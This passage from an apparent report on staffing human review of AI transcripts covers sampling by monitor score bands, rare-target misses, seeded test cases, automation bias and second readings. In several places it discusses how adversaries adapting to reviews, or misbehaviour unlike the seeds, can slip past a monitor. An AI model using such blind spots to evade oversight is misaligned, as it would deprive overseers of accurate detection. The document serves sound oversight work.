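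| Suspected adversary | 60 | 90 | 30 | 5 | 15 | 14 |

The finds are based on the example week's rates, which a new deployment might not match. The team should therefore explore more at first, while it doesn't yet know what the scores mean for the new model or its users. A stable system needs less exploration, but the team should keep some random reads because it can't otherwise tell whether the system is still stable.

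If the team suspects someone is adapting to its reviews, it should move towards the split that makes an opponent's gains equal across bands. It should also choose the 60 high-band reads at random, so that nobody can predict them.

A team that can review only 20 transcripts a week, about as many as Anthropic's researcher was reading in full in February, should allocate nearly all of its reviews by expected value. In Park and colleagues' test, with a budget of 36 reviews, ranking answers by risk led to about four repaired errors, and ranking them by review value led to about 35. At two random low-band reads a week, the team would need more than four years to have an even chance of opening an unnamed case. It would do better to rely on user complaints, comparisons between models, and seeds that test the automated stages without using any reading time.

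### Why people miss what they open

The figures given so far for this division assume that reviewers recognise every bad transcript they read. In practice, people miss some of what they are looking for, and they miss a larger share when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. The miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to Chen and Howe's *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016).

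The effect also appears among experts doing their normal work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without to a hospital's screening work over nine months. About 1% of the cases the radiologists saw had cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the 14 radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The laboratory readers knew they were in a study, so rarity may not explain the whole difference, though Evans and colleagues argue that people would be more careful with patients they believed were real.

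*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications. When targets are rare, people are more likely to answer that nothing is there, but they can still tell targets from other items about as well. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average may be too high.

The rarity of each kind of target matters too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a search game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the kinds that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The unnamed cases make up 0.14% of the low band, just under that lower threshold.

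Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many misses were hasty responses, which largely disappeared when people could correct their answers. Chen and Howe note that allowing corrections did not remove the effect in harder searches. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, blame drifting attention instead. A reviewer who misjudges a transcript after reading it for ten minutes is much more likely to have lost attention than to have pressed a button too quickly. All these experiments used images, so the size of the effect for transcripts is unknown.

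The team can still reduce the problem by shuffling all 200 reviews together and hiding the scores. About 18% of the shuffled pile is bad, counting seeds. If one person read the 60 middle, low and unflagged transcripts separately, less than 1% of them would be bad, which is close to the conditions in the mammogram study.

### Whether seeds keep reviewers alert

Most attempts to counter the rarity effect have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including pairs of searchers and forced delays. Only bursts of common targets with feedback helped, but they also increased false alarms.

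Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested something closer to seeding. Students searched 250 displays for a letter that appeared in 10% of them. Mixing in 50 extra displays that always contained the letter, and showing the students afterwards where it was, raised detection in the real displays without a noticeable rise in false alarms. A second experiment used two target letters. When all the extra displays contained the same one, detection of the other did not improve.

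Seeds of familiar harms are therefore unlikely to help reviewers notice an unfamiliar one, so the team should vary the harms it seeds. Ten seeds in 200 reviews is one in 20, much lower than the one in six that Becker and colleagues used, so the seeds will measure reviewers' alertness but may not improve it much.

Caruso and colleagues found that the rarity effect was larger when people learned the right answer after every item, probably because nearly every answer confirmed that there was nothing to find. The software in Evans and colleagues' study revealed that a case was planted only when the radiologist tried to file an abnormal report. A review team could do the same, so that seeds don't trigger real investigations, and could report missed seeds in a weekly summary.

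### Fatigue and trust in AI summaries

In February 2026, Anthropic reported careless approvals among its employees, but almost none of the commands they checked were malicious. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) tested this problem with 1,053 paid testers, who each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary approval requests. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

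Those testers were busy with a coding task, and Anthropic was arguing for an automated replacement, so the result probably exaggerates how often a dedicated reviewer would fail. Dedicated reviewers may still get worse over a session, as the testers did, so a team can record the time of day each seed was opened and shorten shifts if reviewers miss more of the later ones.

AI summaries create a different problem, automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. Checking the output may not fix this. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) found that people became more confident in an AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface for checking an agent's work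 also made people more confident and helped them find errors faster, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right but did not rise significantly when it was wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several ways of helping people check facts. Showing them only the evidence the AI had gathered, without its judgement, raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and did not lower accuracy when it was wrong.

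*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), on the review of court rulings against people who did not respond to a lawsuit, is the best counter-evidence. Reviewers caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and the gains from its correct advice outweighed the losses from the mistakes they accepted. That assistant was more accurate than unaided people on every legal requirement they checked.

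A summariser may well be that good on familiar kinds of harm, so reviewers can reasonably use summaries for the 120 high-value transcripts, ideally with links to the relevant passages. The random draws are meant to catch the AI systems' mistakes, so reviewers should read those transcripts themselves and record a verdict before they see any AI judgement.

### What 70% recall does to the counts

If reviewers recognise 70% of the bad transcripts they open, as the radiologists did in the clinic, greedy review finds 28 a week instead of 40, and the mixed division finds about 17 instead of 24, before second readings. Reaching an even chance of catching an unnamed case takes about 35 weeks instead of 24.

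The estimates also shrink, so the flagged pool appears to hold about 115 bad transcripts on average when it really holds 164. Dividing by the catch rate on seeds corrects this, as long as that rate holds for real cases. If reviewers catch 70% of bad transcripts in the high band but only 50% elsewhere, the uncorrected figure is 102, and dividing by 0.7 raises it to 146, which is still too low. The team should therefore plant seeds that resemble transcripts from every band.

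When reviewers miss a bad transcript, they also create a wrong training label. Among the 120 high-value reads, reviewers would clear about seven bad transcripts each week. If the company retrains its monitor on those verdicts, it teaches the monitor to ignore similar cases.

### What second readings cost

After reviewers with 70% recall have cleared a high-band transcript, there is still a 7% chance that it is bad. A second reader who also catches 70%, and whose mistakes are independent of the first reader's, has about a 5% chance of finding something. The alternatives compare as follows:

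| Next review | Chance of a find |
|---|---|
| New transcript from the high band | 14% |
| Second reading of a cleared high-band transcript | 4.9% |
| New transcript from the middle band | 1.4% |

Reading every transcript twice is a poor use of a small budget. With 200 reviews, the team would find about 18 bad transcripts if it read 100 from the high band twice, compared with 28 if it read 200 once. But once the team has read the whole high band, it finds more bad transcripts with second readings there than with first readings in the middle band.

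Assuming that two readers' misses are independent probably overstates the value of a second reading. Chen and Howe cite an earlier finding that when one searcher misses a target, the other tends to miss it too. If second readers catch only 30% of what first readers missed, a second reading has about a 2% chance of finding something.

Chen and Howe also compared second readings with seeding at the same workload. In one arrangement, two people checked every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person checked each image and used the time saved to check extra images that always contained a target. Seeding seemed to produce more finds and more false alarms, with no convincing improvement in people's ability to tell targets from non-targets. Each experiment had only 14 first-stage observers, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

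In the example division, giving ten transcripts a second reading would recover about one missed transcript every two weeks. The main value of these readings is to check reviewers on real cases, since seeds are only imitations. The team should choose the transcripts at random from those a reviewer cleared, and hide the first verdict from the second reader. Transcripts judged bad don't need to be included, because colleagues already look at them again when deciding whether to act.

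An AI model could reread all the cleared transcripts much more cheaply. In Anthropic's test, the automated check blocked 800 dangerous commands that people had approved, while people blocked only six that it had allowed. The best choice would be a model that misses different things than the monitor does. People could then read only the cases where the model disagreed with the first reviewer.

### Warning signs

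| Sign | What may be wrong | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all finds are of one kind | The ranking favours a familiar harm, or one source dominates the list | Fix the cause, cap reads of that kind, and check whether the random draws show others |
| Random draws turn up bad transcripts with low scores | The monitor doesn't recognise a kind of harm, or users have learned to avoid high scores | Read the most similar transcripts, revise and retest the monitor, and increase low-band reads |
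| Seeds disappear between stages | A filter, sampling rule or logging fault is removing real cases too | Find the stage that lost them, repair it, and rerun the traffic it handled |
| The backlog keeps growing | Flags are increasing, transcripts are getting longer, or the always-read list is too broad | Narrow the list or add readers, and draw a random subset of what is waiting |
| The flag rate suddenly falls | Logging has failed, the monitor has changed, or behaviour has changed | Run seeds the same day and compare the logs with billing records |

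With 20 low-band reads a week, the team should expect one find about every 25 weeks even if nothing has changed, so a single find doesn't prove that the monitor has got worse. Two within four weeks would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. The kind of harm matters more than the count, though, and one example of a new kind is enough to start a search for others.

A backlog can bias the estimates, because busy reviewers tend to put off the longest transcripts. If they can finish only 45 of the 60 random draws, the team should choose those 45 at random within each band and increase the weights accordingly. Cutting every band by a quarter, for example, raises each weight by a third.

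When the flag rate falls, seeds help narrow down the cause. If the monitor stops flagging seeds that it used to flag, the fault is probably in the pipeline. If it still flags them and the logs are complete, the traffic has changed. Users or models may be behaving better, or their misbehaviour may no longer resemble the seeds. The flag rate alone doesn't show which of these has happened, so the team should move reviews to the low band and unflagged traffic until it has a better idea.
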